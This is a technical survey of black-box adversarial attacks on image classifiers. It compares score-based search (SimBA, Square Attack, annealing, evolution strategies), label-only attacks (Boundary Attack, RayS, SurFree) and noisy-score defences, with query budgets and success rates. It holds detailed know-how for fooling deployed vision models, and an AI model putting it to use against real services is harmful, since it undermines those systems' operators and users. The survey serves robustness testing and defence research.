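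SimBA never reuses a direction, so it is the clearest case of a search that can't undo its moves. Andriushchenko and colleagues gave SimBA-DCT 10,000 queries per image and found that its success rate levelled off once the perturbations reached the l2 limit of 5. With steps of 0.2, it reaches that limit after 625 accepted steps, or roughly 900 queries, so most of the 10,000 queries were useless. SimBA-DCT failed on 12.7% of the images for a ResNet-50 and 35.5% for Inception v3. Square Attack, whose later moves can overwrite earlier ones, failed on 0.7% and 7.1%. The two attacks also use different patterns, so the ability to correct mistakes doesn't explain the whole gap.

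### Accepting equal losses

Suppose a service rounds probabilities to two decimals and the true class has a probability of 0.974, reported as 0.97. Several moves would each lower the probability by 0.004, to 0.970, which the service would still report as 0.97. A search that requires a strict improvement, as Square Attack does, would reject them all and be stuck.

A search that also accepts equal losses can make three such moves in a row and reach 0.962, which appears as 0.96. It will accept some harmful moves, but it can't drift above 0.975, because the loss would then appear as 0.98 and the search would reject the candidate. Accepting equal losses takes no extra queries and is safest under an l∞ limit, where a useless flip does no harm. Under an l2 or pixel limit, drifting may use up part of the allowance.

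Clipping can also make scores flat, because many proposals may become the same image once clipped to the norm limit. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* measured this effect in a targeted attack on CIFAR-10, using DiagonalCMA, an optimiser that learns how widely to vary each number. With clipping, the attack failed on 0.5% of the images and took a mean of 984 queries on the rest. With each change written instead as ε·tanh(s), which stays inside the limit, it never failed and took a mean of 840 queries.

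Square Attack can waste queries in the same way. If a new square falls inside an area that already has a single colour, it has a one-in-eight chance of getting that colour again, which leaves the image unchanged. Comparing the candidate with the current image before sending it avoids the wasted query.

### Simulated annealing and late acceptance

At a true local optimum, accepting equal losses doesn't help, and the search has to accept a worse image for a while. Simulated annealing does this at random. It always keeps a candidate that lowers the loss, and keeps one that raises it by Δ with probability

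> P(accept) = exp(−Δ/T)

T is the temperature, which starts high and falls during the run. In the earlier example with two squares, a hill climber gets stuck at (+,+), where the margin loss is 0.10. Flipping one square raises the loss to 0.12 or 0.15, depending on the square, and flipping both lowers it to −0.05. With T = 0.05, annealing accepts the flip to 0.12 with probability exp(−0.4), or 67%, and the flip to 0.15 with probability exp(−1), or 37%. From either image, flipping the other square fools the model. With T = 0.005, the two probabilities fall to 1.8% and 0.005%, and the search behaves almost like hill climbing.

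If the temperature stays constant, the search takes an average of 5.9 queries to get from (+,+) to a wrong answer at T = 0.05, and about 220 at T = 0.005. Accepting every move would take only 4 queries, but only because the example has just four images. On a real image, most moves late in a run raise the loss. If a typical one raises it by 0.01, annealing at T = 0.05 accepts 82% of them, and the loss climbs.

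The temperature also has to suit the scale of the loss. A temperature of 0.05 may work for probabilities but be far too low for logits, where one move can change the margin by 1 or more. At that temperature, the search would accept a move that worsens the margin by 1 with probability exp(−1/0.05), or about two in a billion.

Late acceptance avoids this problem because it only compares losses. It accepts a candidate that is better than either the current image or the one from L steps ago. For example, if L is 50 and the loss was 0.14 fifty steps ago and is 0.10 now, the search can accept a candidate at 0.12. But if the loss stays at 0.10 for 50 steps, both comparisons are with 0.10, and the rule becomes ordinary hill climbing. L therefore has to be longer than the usual wait between improvements, which is about 100 queries when only 1% of moves help. Late acceptance is used mainly for timetables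 and route planning, so how well it would work on images is uncertain.

#### Annealing against differential evolution

The main experiment with annealing on images is from 2022. Zhou, Agrawal and Manocha (2022), in *Optimizing One-pixel Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, let an attack change 25 pixels of an ImageNet picture, with up to 15,000 queries. They compared annealing with differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidates and makes new ones by adding the difference between two members to a third. They used generalised annealing, which has a more complicated acceptance rule and the cooling schedule

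> T(t) = T(1) · (2^(q−1) − 1) / ((1 + t)^(q−1) − 1)

where t is the iteration and q sets the speed. With q = 2 this is simply T(1)/t, so the temperature is a hundredth of its starting value after 100 iterations.

The target, a ResNet-18, classified 83 of 100 pictures correctly. Differential evolution reduced this to 72 and annealing to 11, which are success rates of 13% and 87%. The annealing run started from pixels chosen with the help of another attack, but a random start worked nearly as well, leaving 13 correct. (For the assisted start, one table gives 13 and another gives 11, but the reported query averages only fit 11. They also appear to count the 17 pictures that the network already got wrong as successes.)

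Both methods had the same budget, so that doesn't explain the gain. Zhou and colleagues suggest that annealing is better suited to discrete choices and that a population-based search wastes queries on unimportant parts of the picture. They didn't run a hill climber with the same moves, though, so the benefit of accepting worse images is unknown. It may be small, since Sparse-RS, which accepts only improvements, reduced a ResNet-50's robust accuracy to 4.2% when it could change 50 pixels.

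### Exclusion lists and larger neighbourhoods

An exclusion list temporarily prevents a search from repeating recent moves. LocSearchAdv chooses five pixels per round and excludes them for 30 rounds, so its list covers at most 150 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. Even a list this small is useful because the attack searches only around its latest changes and could otherwise keep choosing the same five pixels.

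An exclusion list can also get a search out of a local optimum. At (+,+) in the two-square example, the search queries both flips, accepts the less harmful one, which gives a value of 0.12, and forbids undoing it. The only remaining move is to flip the other square, which fools the model on the third query.

A list of moves already rejected is more useful to an ordinary hill climber. If the current image hasn't changed and the model always gives the same scores, repeating a rejected move gives the same result. Trying all 192 block flips takes about 1,120 queries on average when the search draws them at random with repeats, but 192 when it draws without repeats. The search clears the list when it accepts a move, because the other flips may then have different effects.

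With a larger neighbourhood, in which one move can flip either square or both, the search gets from (+,+) to a wrong answer in two queries on average. But 192 blocks form 18,336 pairs, more than a budget of 10,000 queries can cover. Square Attack could use fewer queries by changing the size of its squares, because each size defines its own neighbourhood. An image that no 9-pixel square improves may still improve with a 25-pixel one, so a stalled search could go back to larger squares for a while.

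### Restarts

A restart gives up the current image and its progress. If one run succeeds with probability s, it fails with probability 1 − s. The chance that r independent runs all fail is (1 − s)ʳ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

> 1 − (1 − s)ʳ

Restarted runs must differ in their starting image or their random moves. SignHunter tries its flips in a fixed order, so restarting it from the same signs would repeat the run.

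This formula applies to a single image. Testers who put the average success rate across images into it will overestimate how much restarts help, because restarts help most on images of medium difficulty. The table shows three sets of images that all have a 50% success rate after one run.

| Chance of success per run | 1 run | 3 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every image | 50% | 87.5% | 99.9% |
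| 0.9 on half, 0.1 on half | 50% | 63.5% | 82.6% |
| 1 on half, 0 on half | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an MNIST network that had been trained on l∞-limited adversarial images, using perturbations with an l2 limit of 3. One run of PGD, a white-box attack, left 57.6% robust accuracy, ten runs left 29.8%, and a hundred left 12.7%. If every image had been equally difficult, ten runs would have left 0.576¹⁰, or 0.4%. A single run of Square Attack with 10,000 queries left 0.6%, so switching to a better search method helped far more than running PGD a hundred times.

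#### Fifty runs of 20,000 queries

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack 50 times per image on robust MNIST networks with an l∞ limit of 0.3. Each run used up to 20,000 queries, for a maximum of a million per image. The attack left one network with 88.25% robust accuracy, compared with 88.13% for the best white-box attack. On another network, trained with a method called TRADES, it left 92.58%, lower than the previous best of 93.33%.

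It is unclear how much of this came from the restarts. In a separate test on the first network, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the attack once per image and repeated the test with ten random seeds. Robust accuracy averaged 87.0%, lower than after 50 restarts. That can only be because the images were different, since the single runs used 1,000 images and the restarts used 10,000.

Across the ten seeds, the result had a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points, or one image in 1,000, but restarts could still help. Suppose that the attack has a 1% chance of succeeding per run on each of 100 images and that its result on every other image is certain. The number of successes would also have a standard deviation of about one image, yet 50 runs would be expected to solve about 39 of those 100 images (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%). To find out whether restarts are worthwhile, a tester has to rerun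 the attack on the surviving images and count the new successes.

*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* divides the same million queries differently, into five runs of 10,000 to 400,000 queries. Its population-based method left the first network with 88.53% robust accuracy, slightly more than the 88.25% left by Square Attack. The two attacks also make different moves, so this comparison doesn't show that many short runs are better than a few long ones.

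### Populations of images with the same number of queries

A population-based optimiser keeps several images and combines information from them. One image can be stuck while the others are still improving, so such methods seem well suited to problems with many local optima.

Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, argue that adversarial attacks are an optimization problem with many local optima. They tested a local search that raises one random colour value at a time and keeps the change if the objective is at least as good as before. Once the model errs, the search shrinks each changed value as far as it can. They ran it on each image with many random seeds (the paper gives the number as both 100 and 1,000) and got different perturbations, which they take as proof of their claim.

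A search like this can end in different places even if there is only one best perturbation. In a simple example, the margin is 0.9, and raising any of three colour values from 0 to 1 lowers it by 0.5, in proportion to the rise. The search raises two values to 1, which fools the model, and then shrinks one of them to just over 0.8. It ends near (0.8, 1, 0), (0.8, 0, 1) or (0, 0.8, 1), depending on the seed. The shortest perturbation is unique, with all three values just above 0.6, and a search that could change several values together could move directly to it. The experiment shows that a search that changes one value at a time gets stuck. The attack problem may well have many local optima for other moves too, but showing that would require other evidence.

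Zarzecki and Arabas then compare seven population-based optimisers, including a genetic algorithm and four versions of differential evolution. Each used a population of 500 for up to 500 generations, or up to 250,000 queries per image. On CIFAR-10, with an l∞ limit of 0.1 and no penalty on the size of the change, success rates ranged from 1.3% to 28.6%. Every success came at a count of 1.0, which probably means the first generation. If so, the optimisers succeeded only when random noise fooled the model almost at once. Adding a mild size penalty raised the genetic algorithm's success rate to 61.0%. The comparison doesn't include their own local search or Square Attack, so it can't show that an attacker needs a global optimiser.

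#### Where a population helps

In *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021) limited three methods to 10,000 queries each. All three searched for a 32 × 32 pattern that is enlarged to fit the image. The simplest, the (1+1)-ES, is a hill climber. It adds random noise to the whole pattern, keeps the result if it is better, and adjusts the strength of the noise as it goes. NES estimates a gradient. CMA-ES draws 25 patterns at a time and learns which values should change together.

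Consensus-based optimisation also keeps a population. In each round it computes an average of its images, with more weight on those with a lower loss. Each image then moves towards that average and receives random noise, with more noise for images farther from it. The table compares these methods with Square Attack for untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50, all with an l∞ limit of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. The last column includes failed runs.

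| Search | Images per round | Moves | Success rate | Mean queries, successes | Mean queries, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1+1)-ES | 1 | Noise on a coarse grid | 70.7% | 89 | 2,994 |
| NES | 1 | Noise on a coarse grid | 89.8% | 533 | 1,496 |
| CMA-ES | 25 | Noise on a coarse grid | 99.9% | 281 | 294 |
| Consensus-based | 50 | Noise on a coarse grid | 99.9% | 250 | 259 |
| Consensus-based | 10 | Random squares | 100% | 96 | 96 |
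| Square Attack | 1 | Random squares | 100% | 73 | 73 |

When the moves are noise, CMA-ES still outperforms the (1+1)-ES on an equal budget, and its advantage is even larger in harder tests. With the limit at 0.01, CMA-ES succeeded on 83.5% of the images and the (1+1)-ES on 22.1%, and in targeted attacks the rates were 77.1% and 6.2%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that CMA-ES does better because its population explores better, but it also learns better moves during the run, and their experiment can't separate the two effects.

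The gain disappears when the moves are random squares. Square Attack uses the same accept-if-better rule as the (1+1)-ES but never failed, so the rule alone can't explain why the (1+1)-ES got stuck on 29% of the images. Consensus-based optimisation improved a lot when given the same kind of squares, but it still took more queries than Square Attack and failed slightly more often on Inception v3 (1.2% of the images against 0.3%). These figures come from three papers with different samples of images, so the small differences mean little, but the difference between 73 and 2,994 queries is far too large to be due to sampling.

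Consensus-based optimisation did worse in targeted attacks. With noise on a coarse grid and up to 100,000 queries, it failed on 3.5% of the images when attacking Inception v3 and took a mean of 14,478 queries on the rest. Square Attack succeeded on every image, with a mean of 4,584 queries.

One-pixel attacks are the best case for a population, because the loss gives little guidance when moving the changed pixel slightly can make its effect disappear. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* compares five methods on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. With up to 10,000 queries on Inception v3, consensus-based optimisation succeeded on 7.5% of them, differential evolution on 7.1%, a (1+1) search on 4.3%, and two methods that estimate gradients on about 2.5% each. On AlexNet, an older network, with up to 40,000 queries, consensus-based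 optimisation succeeded on 15.0%, differential evolution on 15.4% and the (1+1) search on 5.9%. The successful (1+1) runs on Inception v3 took only 32 queries on average, while the failed ones continued to 10,000. The comparison doesn't include restarts, but that budget has room for dozens of short ones, which might have closed some of the gap.

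## Searching when the model returns only a label

SimBA and Square Attack rely on scores. If the model returns only a label, nearly every small change to a photograph of a cat still gives "cat". The loss has one value wherever the model is right and another wherever it is wrong, so it is flat except for a jump at the decision boundary, and the search has no slope to follow.

Label-only attacks therefore start from an image that the model already misclassifies, however different it looks, and move it towards the original. The search accepts a candidate if the model still misclassifies it and it is closer to the original. The search minimises this distance instead of a loss, and the attacker can calculate it without querying the model. Because the attack starts with a misclassified image, its success depends on how close it gets to the original before the query budget runs out.

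### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which they present as the first effective search of this kind for ImageNet networks. An untargeted attack starts from random noise, and a targeted one from a picture of the target class. Each round then goes like this:

1. Draw random noise and scale its length to a fraction δ of the current distance from the original.
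2. Add the noise to the current image, then project the result onto the sphere around the original that passes through the current image. This sideways step leaves the distance unchanged.
3. Query the result. If the model gives the true class, discard it and start a new round.
4. Otherwise, move it inward, towards the original, by a fraction ε of the distance, and query again. Keep it if the model still errs.

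Here ε is the size of the inward step, not the norm limit. Suppose the distance is 10, δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.01. The sideways step is 1 long, and the inward step reduces the distance to 9.9. At this rate, 69 accepted rounds halve the distance. If half of each kind of step passes, a round takes 1.5 queries on average and a quarter of rounds are accepted, so halving the distance takes about 414 queries.

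Plain noise without steps 2 and 4 would almost never bring the image closer. In a space of 150,528 values, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the line back to the original, so a step of length 1 increases the distance from 10 to √101, or about 10.05. To end up closer, the step would have to move more than 0.05 towards the original, which is 19 standard deviations from the average. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2019) proves an upper bound on the chance of success. For a fixed distance and noise strength, the bound falls with the square of the number of values.

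The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of these steps should land on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the step is too long for the local shape of the boundary, and the attack reduces δ. If the share is near 50% or higher, the attack increases δ. It reduces ε when too few inward steps pass and increases it when many do. The run has converged when ε is close to zero.

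Given enough queries, the Boundary Attack finds adversarial images very close to the originals. On 250 ImageNet pictures and a ResNet-50, the median squared change per colour value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, an l2 length of about 0.12 on a 224 × 224 image. Two white-box attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, reached 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. But the Boundary Attack took an average of 1.2 million queries per image to converge, which would cost $1,800 at the price Google charged Guo and colleagues. Brendel and colleagues point out that an attacker who only wants an invisible change needs far fewer queries.

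The search also has local optima. Ten runs on the same picture converged to two different perturbations, but both were at similar distances from the original, so restarting the search would have helped little for that picture.

### Binary search to the boundary

A noise image usually lies far beyond the boundary, and most label-only attacks begin by searching the straight line between the noise image and the original. Binary search queries the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the boundary, and repeats.

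Suppose that the noise image is at distance 40 and the boundary is at 13. The queries go as follows:

| Query | Distance | Model's answer | Boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | wrong | 0 and 20 |
| 2 | 10 | cat | 10 and 20 |
| 3 | 15 | wrong | 10 and 15 |
| 4 | 12.5 | cat | 12.5 and 15 |
| 5 | 13.75 | wrong | 12.5 and 13.75 |
| 6 | 13.125 | wrong | 12.5 and 13.125 |
| 7 | 12.8125 | cat | 12.8125 and 13.125 |

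The attack keeps the image at 13.125, the closest one that the model got wrong. In general:

> queries = log₂(length of the line / precision), rounded up

Binary search locates the boundary to within 1% of the line's length in 7 queries, and to within 0.1% in 10. An attack that runs a search for every candidate soon uses up a small query budget. If the line crosses the boundary several times, the search finds one of the crossings, but not necessarily the nearest.

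### RayS: flipping signs without a score

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) applies the idea behind SignHunter to label-only attacks under an l∞ limit. A direction gives every colour value a plus or a minus, and its radius is how much every value must rise or fall, according to its sign, before the model misclassifies the image. RayS looks for the direction with the smallest radius. It starts with a plus for every value, a direction that turns the image white if followed far enough, and then flips the signs in ever smaller blocks.

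RayS saves most of its queries by first checking each new direction once, at the smallest radius found so far. Suppose the image shows a cat and this radius is 0.20. RayS flips the left half of the direction's signs, queries the image at 0.20 and gets "cat", so it drops the flip after one query. It then flips the right half and gets "fox", so it runs a binary search between 0 and 0.20, which takes 8 queries for a precision of 0.001. The check is reliable only if the model keeps misclassifying the image beyond the boundary. If the ray crosses back into the true class before 0.20, RayS may reject a direction with a smaller radius.

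(Anyone who implements RayS from the paper should check the binary search. The printed version appears to swap its two branches, and lowers the upper end when the model is still right.)

Chen and Gu allowed each attack up to 10,000 queries per image and tested it on 1,000 correctly classified images per network. HopSkipJump, the strongest competing attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, sends random probes around a boundary point to estimate which way the boundary faces. On ImageNet the strongest competitor was Sign-OPT, which estimates how the distance to the boundary changes with direction. It succeeded on only 36.0% of the images for ResNet-50 and 39.9% for Inception v3. The query counts in the table include only successful attacks.

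| Target and l∞ limit | RayS success rate | RayS queries, mean / median | HopSkipJump success rate | HopSkipJump queries, mean / median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network, 0.3 | 100% | 107 / 47 | 91.2% | 162 / 154 |
| CIFAR-10 network, 0.031 | 99.8% | 793 / 344 | 99.7% | 1,022 / 714 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 0.05 | 99.8% | 574 / 296 | 19.9% | 750 / 183 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet, 0.05 | 98.9% | 748 / 370 | 23.7% | 652 / 362 |

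Square Attack, which uses the model's scores, needed a mean of 73 queries and a median of 11 on a ResNet-50 with the same limit. Without scores, the attack therefore needed about 8 times as many queries by the mean and 27 times as many by the median, although the two tests used different samples of images.

Labels can also be more reliable than scores. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with a defence called feature scattering, RayS left 44.5% robust accuracy after up to 40,000 queries, compared with 70.4% for white-box PGD and 55.3% for Square Attack. On an adversarially trained network, RayS was slightly weaker than the other two, leaving 54.0% compared with 50.6% for PGD and 52.7% for Square Attack. Chen and Gu suggest that a loss can be a misleading measure of how promising an unfinished image is, whereas the closer of two images on the boundary is clearly the better one. This explanation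 is only partial, since the closer image may still lead to a local optimum. Still, the feature scattering result gives testers a good reason to run a label-only attack even when scores are available.

#### Cheaper comparisons and better starts

*ADBA* (2024) avoids most of RayS's binary searches by comparing two flips at the same radius. If only one still fools the model, the attack keeps that flip without measuring its exact radius. If both do, it tries smaller radii until one fails. If each flip independently has probability p of fooling the model at a given radius, exactly one does so with probability 2p(1 − p), so a query is most likely to separate them when p = ½. This fits *ADBA*'s choice to test at the median of the distribution of boundary distances.

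The starting direction matters most when the budget is below about 100 queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the all-plus start with a pattern computed from the image's own frequencies, a step that takes no queries. It also keeps connected areas of this pattern together, because RayS's equal blocks can split these areas and combine helpful flips with harmful ones.

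Random guessing would be impractical when the model returns only a label. Liu and colleagues calculate that, on CIFAR-10, it would take about 1.5 × 10¹³ random sign patterns to have an even chance of finding one with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the gradient (1 is perfect alignment), assuming an unknown constant in their bound is 1.

In a targeted attack, even finding a first direction that reaches the target class is difficult. The straight line to a picture of the target class always ends in that class, but replacing the line with plus and minus signs discards how far each value has to move. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 5,000 such directions per network at 200 radii each. On an ImageNet DenseNet-121, only 10.1% reached the target class at any radius, compared with 0.5% of directions taken from pictures of other classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the rates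 were 38.7% and 21.5%. *GuidedRay* therefore makes many varied copies of target-class pictures and tests each resulting direction with a single query before starting RayS's search.

### SurFree's random directions

While HopSkipJump queries the model to estimate the boundary's orientation, the adversarial image gets no closer to the original. *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer) skips the estimate and uses those queries to try more directions.

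Suppose that the current image lies on the boundary at distance d from the original. SurFree draws a random direction perpendicular to the line between the two images. This direction and the line define a plane, and the attack searches a circle in that plane with the two images at opposite ends of a diameter. Turning by an angle θ, as seen from the original, gives a point on the circle at distance

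> d · cos θ

A turn of 30° therefore shortens the distance by 13%, 20° by 6% and 10° by 1.5%. With the starting settings, the attack tries +30°, −30°, +20°, −20°, +10° and −10° in turn and stops at the first image that the model gets wrong. It then uses a binary search of up to 10 queries to look for a slightly larger angle that also works. If all six angles fail, SurFree drops the direction and reduces the largest angle by 2%.

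The circle is the best path if the boundary is flat, because each of its points is then more likely to be misclassified than any other point in the plane at the same distance on the same side. If one angle works, every smaller angle on that side works too, so the attack tries the largest first. Real boundaries curve, but on MNIST, Maho and colleagues found that correcting for curvature took more queries than it saved.

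The choice of random directions matters a lot, as it did for SimBA. On ImageNet with a ResNet-18, using directions made of independent pixels gave a mean l2 distance from the original image of 27.2 after 100 queries and 17.2 after 1,000. Using low-frequency waves in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, with strengths adapted to the image, reduced these distances to 17.4 and 10.2, so 100 queries with the waves got about as close as 1,000 with independent pixels.

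### Noise that adapts during the run

The Boundary Attack changes the length of its noise but draws its direction the same way every time. Dong and colleagues' attack instead learns which values are worth changing. It uses a label-only version of the (1+1)-CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that keeps one image and makes one candidate at a time. Each candidate adds noise on a coarse 45 × 45 grid and a pull towards the original. After a success, the attack increases the noise at grid points that have changed a lot in recent successes and chooses those points more often. The pull grows when more than a fifth of recent candidates succeed and shrinks when fewer do.

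Dong and colleagues tested it on 500 pairs of face photographs with SphereFace, a network that decides whether two pictures show the same person. The l2 lengths below are converted from their mean squared errors for 112 × 112 images.

| Queries | Boundary Attack | (1+1)-CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29.4 | 7.8 |
| 5,000 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

At 5,000 queries, the Boundary Attack's image is ten times as far from the original as the full attack's, but by 100,000 queries it is nearly as close. Most of the full attack's early advantage probably comes from the coarse grid. At 10,000 queries, learning the noise strengths reduced the squared error only from 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. Changing only a few values at a time, chosen by their past success, reduced it to 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. The full attack, which also uses the coarse grid, reduced it to 3.4 × 10⁻⁵.

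#### One candidate or a population

*Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos, 2026) compared this attack with DACES, a version of CMA-ES that usually generates 23 candidates at a time. DACES starts at the original and increases the noise until a candidate fools the model. It queries only the closest candidate while the candidates are still far beyond the boundary, about 30% of them as it approaches the boundary, and finally all of them. This allows 80% more rounds with the same query budget.

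Each attack had 30,000 queries on each of 200 images per network. Duwe and colleagues report the area under the curve of l2 distance against queries. Dividing the area by 30,000 gives the average distance over the run:

| Target | DACES | (1+1)-CMA-ES | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet, ViT | 7.1 | 12.7 | 7.3 |
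| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 3.4 | 10.3 | 4.2 |

The population version did clearly better on ImageNet and on both transformers, but not on the small convolutional networks. Its lead can't be attributed to the population alone, because Duwe and colleagues tuned DACES automatically but ran the (1+1)-CMA-ES with its original settings. The (1+1) version also starts from a distant noise image, and the large early distances add to its area even if it later gets just as close. The population does make the attack faster, because a graphics processor can evaluate many candidates at once. An ImageNet attack took 25 seconds with DACES and 300 with the (1+1) version.

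On the ImageNet ViT, the best attack at every budget was CGBA, a geometric attack. Its average distance was 3.4, less than half of DACES's.

### Why success needs a distance and a budget

A label-only attack holds a misclassified image throughout, so its success rate would be 100% if distance didn't matter. The rate depends on the distance that counts as success and on the number of queries allowed. Maho and colleagues varied both, using 350 ImageNet images and a ResNet-18:

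| l2 limit | Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 2,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | SurFree | 90% | 96% | 99% |
| 30 | HopSkipJump | 56% | 88% | 98% |
| 10 | SurFree | 44% | 57% | 73% |
| 10 | HopSkipJump | 13% | 23% | 40% |
| 5 | SurFree | 23% | 31% | 50% |
| 5 | HopSkipJump | 7% | 9% | 13% |

With 2,000 queries, the two attacks look equally good at a limit of 30, but SurFree succeeds almost four times as often at a limit of 5. A larger query budget can also reverse a ranking. QEBA, which estimates gradients from low-frequency probes, overtook SurFree at around 3,750 queries. At 10,000 queries, its mean distance was 2.1, compared with 2.7 for SurFree.

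Rankings also change at very small budgets. Park, Miller and McLaughlin, in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, counted a success when the l2 length of the change was at most 10% of that of the image. This is a loose limit, about 19 for a uniform mid-grey picture of 224 × 224 pixels. These are the success rates on 1,000 ImageNet pictures from 100 classes, with a VGG-16 as the target:

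| Attack | 100 queries | 250 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 5.0% | 6.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Sign-OPT | 11.4% | 13.6% | 14.4% | 15.7% |
| HopSkipJump | 2.2% | 10.2% | 24.0% | 40.8% |
| SQBA, ResNet-18 surrogate | 65.5% | 69.2% | 73.3% | 80.9% |

Sign-OPT succeeds five times as often as HopSkipJump at 100 queries but less than half as often at 1,000. Differences of a percentage point mean little, because the Boundary Attack's success rate fell from 6.8% at 500 queries to 6.2% at 750, which can't happen within a single run that keeps its best image.

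SQBA, Park and colleagues' attack, starts from a surrogate model's gradient, which probably explains most of its lead at 100 queries. The lead nearly disappeared on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, where SQBA succeeded on 22.5% of images after 1,000 queries and HopSkipJump on 22.1%. The surrogate was an ordinary GoogLeNet, whose gradients are probably a poor guide to an adversarially trained network.

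A tester can get the whole curve from one run per image by recording, after every query, the distance from the original to the closest misclassified image found so far. The success rate for any distance limit and query budget is then the share of images whose recorded distance is within the limit after that many queries. This works only if the run continues after its first success. In their tests on undefended networks, Chen and Gu stopped each run once it met the l∞ limit, so their query counts can't be converted to counts for a tighter limit.

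## Searching when the returned scores are noisy or altered

A local search compares each candidate's loss with the current image's loss. So far in this report, the scores used to compute those losses have been accurate apart from rounding. Some defences deliberately make the scores inaccurate, by adding randomness or altering them according to a fixed rule. The search then keeps some bad candidates and discards some good ones.

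### How often noise picks the wrong image

Suppose that one image's true loss is lower than another's by Δ, and that each returned loss contains independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The variances of the two noise terms add up, so the difference between the readings has a standard deviation of √2·σ. The worse image wins if the noise outweighs Δ:

> P(wrong image wins) = Φ(−Δ / (√2·σ))

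Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If Δ is 0.01 and σ is 0.02, the search picks the wrong image with probability Φ(−0.354), or about 36%, compared with 50% if it chose at random.

Averaging n queries of each image divides σ by √n. An error rate of 5% requires a value of −1.645 inside Φ, which gives

> n = 2 · (1.645 · σ/Δ)²

In the example, n is 21.6, so the search needs 22 queries of each image, or 44 for one comparison.

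| Noise σ, as a multiple of Δ | Wrong choice with one query each | Queries of each image for 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 2 |
| 1 | 24% | 6 |
| 2 | 36% | 22 |
| 5 | 44% | 136 |
| 10 | 47% | 542 |

Such reliable comparisons are often a waste of queries. Suppose half of all moves lower the loss by 0.01 and the other half raise it by the same amount. A search that queries each image once keeps 64% of the good moves and 36% of the bad ones, so it still makes progress. Per query, it lowers the loss almost seven times as fast as a search that uses 44 queries per comparison. But if fewer than 36% of the moves help, this search accepts more bad moves than good ones, and the loss rises on average. Averaging is therefore most useful late in a run, when few moves help.

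### A lucky score can freeze the search

The basic loop queries each image once and stores the loss of the one it keeps. When scores are noisy, the stored loss tends to be too low, because the search is more likely to keep an image when noise lowers its measured loss.

Suppose the current image has a true loss of 0.20 and σ is again 0.02. If the search tries 100 candidates with the same true loss, the lowest reading will be about 2.5 standard deviations too low on average, or 0.15. The search keeps that candidate and stores 0.15 as its loss. An image with a true loss of 0.19 then needs a reading below 0.15 to replace it, which happens only 2.3% of the time. If the search measured both images again and compared the new readings, the better image would have the lower one 64% of the time.

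If noise makes the current image's stored score too favorable, the search can keep rejecting better candidates. Querying the current image again alongside every candidate solves this, but it doubles the queries per candidate, so a budget of 10,000 queries covers only 5,000 candidates. Re-measuring the current image after every 50 rejections instead adds only 2% to the queries. Neither option reduces the noise in individual scores.

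### Random noise on the input

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add Gaussian noise to every image that the model receives. Their analysis finds that the protection depends on the size of this noise relative to the attacker's step. If the loss is roughly linear and the attacker steps in a random direction, the ratio is

> σ / typical Δ = ν·√d / s

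where ν is the noise added to each colour value, d is the number of values and s is the l2 length of the step. With ν = 0.01 and a 224 × 224 image, the noise has a length of about 3.9. A 50-pixel square that changes all its values by 0.1 has a length of 8.7, so the ratio is 0.45 and the search misjudges a typical step about 6% of the time. For a 3-pixel square the ratio is 7.5 and the error rate is 46%. The large early squares of Square Attack should therefore survive input noise much better than the small late ones.

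*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) argues that noise too weak to stop a white-box attack can still spoil a black-box attacker's measurements. The noise can also change the predicted label, which lowers the model's accuracy on clean images. Qin and colleagues fine-tune the model on noisy images so that it tolerates more noise at the same accuracy. A single wrong label may be due to the noise, so it makes sense for a tester to query the final image several times.

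### Random scaling of the scores

*Random Logit Scaling* multiplies all of the model's logits by a random positive factor, drawn again for every query. The paper draws it uniformly from 0.5 to 10, or from 0.5 to 1,000. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the label and the clean accuracy stay the same, but the margin changes a lot.

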